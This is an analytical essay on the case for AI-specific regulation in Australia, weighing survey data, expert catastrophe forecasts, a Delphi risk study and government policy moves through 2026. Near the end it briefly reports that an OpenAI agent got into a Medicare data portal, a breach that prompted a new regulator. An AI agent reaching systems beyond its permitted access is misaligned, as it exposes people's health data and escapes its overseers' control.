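- independent audits of high-risk AI systems
- company liability for harm, with redress for the people affected
- more public money for AI safety research.

Public support is a good reason for a democratic government to consider a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy would work. The article relied on experts for evidence of the danger itself, citing three large surveys in which most AI researchers put the chance that superhuman AI would turn out extremely badly at 5% or more.

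In November 2025 Noetel reviewed two books critical of the AI industry, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The University of Queensland's *If we don't control the AI industry* (2025) summarises the review. Noetel warned that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted", with billions or trillions of internal values whose workings are still largely opaque. If he is right, a regulator can't approve an AI system by inspecting its design, as it might a bridge's, and has to rely on testing instead.

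The January 2026 article replied to the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. According to Noetel, the Commission thinks AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort", because badly designed rules could slow innovation and waste productivity gains. It would rather rely on existing privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law, so anyone proposing a new AI law would have to show that existing laws could not deal with the problem.

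Noetel accepted that this logic makes sense, but argued that it overlooks trust:

1. Many Australians avoid AI because they don't trust it or the companies that make it.
2. Safeguards designed for AI would increase their trust.
3. People who trust AI more will use it more.
4. AI-specific rules would therefore help to deliver the productivity gains the Commission wants.

### Whether more trust would lead to more use

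SARA 2025 gives some support to the first two steps, although more people named privacy than distrust of the companies as a barrier. Melbourne Business School also found that 83% of Australians would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurances, such as adherence to international standards and monitoring of accuracy.

The third step has the least evidence, because neither survey tracked what people did after a new safeguard came in. Australians also already use AI a good deal, despite their distrust. In its March 2026 response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) said that 40% of small and medium-sized businesses had adopted AI and that Australia ranks highly for consumer use. Distrust may still hold some people back, but the effect could be small.

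Safeguards also can't reassure people who have never heard of them, and Melbourne Business School found that 90% of Australians were unaware of any law or policy on AI in their country. Safeguards could still build trust indirectly, as they do in aviation, where passengers know that planes rarely crash even though few know who regulates airlines. That kind of trust takes years to build and depends on the safeguards working.

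Even if all three steps are right, the new rules would not have to be specific to AI. If privacy is what puts people off, a stronger Privacy Act, which the Commission could support, might increase use more than safety tests of frontier models would. Noetel also concludes that over-regulation is not a barrier to adoption. His data can't show this, because respondents who know why they avoid the products on offer still don't know which products companies would keep out of Australia if the rules were expensive.

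His better argument for AI-specific law is that consumer laws don't cover the risks of autonomous systems that pursue goals. He points out that aviation, nuclear power and medicines all have their own rules. The government instead compares AI to electricity and the internet, which are used in every industry. But Noetel's main proposals are narrower than regulating all AI. Mandatory safety testing of frontier systems would affect a small number of large developers, while existing law would still cover a shop's customer-service chatbot.

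### The claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying

In his article, Noetel compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day, and says this is at least 4,000 times the risk of commercial flying. Using AI experts' estimates, he puts the figure at 30,000. He doesn't show the calculation, but the comparison suggests how he got 4,000. Five crashes a day with about 330 people on each plane would kill roughly 600,000 people a year, which is 4,000 times the roughly 150 a year who, by his count, die in commercial flying.

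The 600,000 is an expected number of deaths, calculated by multiplying the deaths in each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Noetel cites forecasts that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%. These figures probably come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the lead author, defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

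The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Their forecasts come close to Noetel's lower figure, assuming a world population of 8 billion, a period of 75 years and a death toll of exactly 10% in any catastrophe short of extinction. With the same assumptions, the experts' forecasts come close to his higher figure if extinction makes up 3 percentage points of their 12%.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
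|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% (assumed) |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe | 1.62% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 43 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 580,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths | about 3,900 | about 28,000 |

This is a reconstruction, and Noetel may have used a different method. If it is right, he compared deaths per year for both risks, which is fair. But his article also gives the risk of flying as 1 in 30 million per flight, and readers who start from that number will get a different answer. A 2% risk over 75 years is about 1 in 3,750 a year. One year of that risk is 8,000 times the risk of a single flight if the catastrophe kills everyone, and 800 times if it kills a tenth of humanity. For someone who takes 100 flights a year, the yearly risk from AI is 80 or 8 times the yearly risk from flying.

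Noetel calls this the level of risk Australians "currently face", but the calculation gives an average for the whole period to 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer estimates, from May and June 2026, using the same 10% threshold:

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
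| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are close to the range Noetel used. With slow progress, the yearly risk up to 2030 is about 0.02%, slightly below the average for the century. With rapid progress it is about 0.2%, above the average. So the calculation could overstate or understate the present risk, depending on how fast AI improves.

The biggest weakness of Noetel's case is that it depends on forecasts nobody can check yet. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and few changed their minds after months of debate. Noetel describes the forecasters as people with proven track records, but the superforecasters' records cover questions about the next two years or so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's first 38 results and found no link between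 short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

The choice of participants may have raised the experts' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The question's format can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. The effect on experts is probably much smaller, because many had already settled on a view, but the tournament did not measure it.

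The best defence of Noetel's claim is that it holds even if the forecasts are far too high. If they are 100 times too high, AI is still about 40 times as dangerous as flying. For the two to be equal, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 200,000, and it is hard to justify that much confidence about a technology changing this quickly. Critics can reply that the forecasters can't justify 2% either. That is a good reason to distrust the 4,000 figure, but not to assume that AI already meets the aviation standard.

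The comparison is less useful for deciding what Australia should do, because an Australian law can't make the risk from AI developed in the United States and China as low as the risk of flying. The case for such a law has to be that a smaller reduction in risk is worth the cost.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues (2026) have since collected their own expert estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds of a Delphi study that began in September 2025. For each of the 24 risks they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

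On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. They also estimated the risks if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them:

| Risk | No extra action | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
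| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

These figures support regulation better than the aviation comparison does, because they suggest that affordable measures could cut several of the worst risks by about half. The experts also assigned most of the responsibility for acting to governments and developers of general-purpose AI. But the researchers didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and each expert could have had different "pragmatic efforts" in mind.

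The Delphi study defined "catastrophic" as more than 1 million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial losses, or an equivalent harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The forecasting tournament set a far higher threshold of about 800 million deaths, and its estimates for 2030 were correspondingly lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%. A very costly series of cyberattacks could meet the Delphi definition without killing anyone, so a risk can be among the 18 without threatening human extinction.

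In UQ News' *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Noetel summarized the results as at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. This figure is conservative if the experts' estimates are right, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the 21.5% estimated for the most likely one. But the 18 risks can't be added together, because they overlap and one may cause another.

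The panel was probably more worried about AI risk than AI experts in general. The team looked for specialists in AI risk, let people nominate themselves and asked them to rate only the risks they specialised in. Of the 826 experts it invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and the most worried may have been the most eager to reply. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also says many of the study's authors took part as experts. The authors include Greg Sadler, spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the results.

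### How campaigners used the surveys

Ready Research and UQ said they ran SARA 2024 to produce "evidence for action", and campaigners soon used it as evidence. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, released in August 2024 during a Senate inquiry into AI, cited the 80% result and the public's wish to prevent catastrophe. Good Ancestors, the charity Sadler runs, listed a survey of Australians' views on AI risk among the main resources for its evidence to the inquiry.

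SARA 2024 appeared again in the 2025 federal election campaign, when Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) used it to support an open letter calling for an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act. The letter compared AI safety to aviation safety, and months later SARA 2025 asked the public about the same comparison. The question therefore tested a campaign message as well as measuring opinion, though nothing suggests that the campaign chose it.

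### What the government did

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia joined other countries in committing to "create or expand" AI safety institutes. By March 2025 it was the only signatory without one, according to Australians for AI Safety. A Senate committee's 2024 report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI that would also cover general-purpose models.

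The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025 and published its National AI Plan a week later. Noetel wanted the institute's head to focus on frontier AI safety and have "credibility in Silicon Valley", so that they could recruit scarce talent and negotiate with AI companies for access to their systems. He reasoned that other parts of government already dealt with current risks and AI adoption. Saeri added that the institute should concentrate on risks of severe or catastrophic harm and would need enough money for staff and computing.

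The institute is not a regulator and has no power to demand access, so it needs the kind of negotiator Noetel described. Its budget is A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The British institute has £66 million a year, roughly 18 times as much at two Australian dollars to the pound. The Australian government said in the March 2026 document setting out its institute's budget that existing laws would remain the foundation of its approach, which was closer to the Productivity Commission's position than to Noetel's.

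A security breach then changed the government's approach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI revealed the breach only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November the government announced a new AI safety regulator and binding duties for frontier developers. The duties include risk assessments, incident reports and outside evaluation of models, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects the legislation in early 2027.

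If it passes, Noetel and colleagues will have much of what they asked for in 2024:

| Proposal in March 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety lab | The AI Safety Institute, announced in 2025 |
| Dedicated regulator | Announced, but not yet in law |
| Independent audits | Outside evaluation planned for frontier models |
| Company liability and redress | Civil penalties planned, amounts not set |

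There is no good evidence that either survey led the government to create the institute. The government's response to the Senate inquiry does not mention SARA. SARA 2025 came too late to have much effect on that decision, since its technical report is dated the day after the announcement. When the government announced the institute, Sadler credited the experts and citizens who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted members of parliament. The government also had its Seoul promise to keep, and the Business Council of Australia was among the groups asking for an institute.

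The timing of the new regulator suggests even more clearly that the breach prompted the change, rather than the surveys. SARA 2024 reported 86% support for a regulator in March 2024. Two years later the government was still relying on existing laws, but it changed course within months of learning about the breach. The surveys may have helped indirectly, by giving campaigners figures to quote and showing politicians that regulation would be popular, but nobody has measured that effect.

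The breach is also a more direct answer to the Productivity Commission than the survey is. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that a rapid review of the incident proposed a duty to report misaligned AI behaviour and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. Those proposals point to specific gaps in existing law, which someone who sees AI regulation as a last resort would ask for before supporting it.
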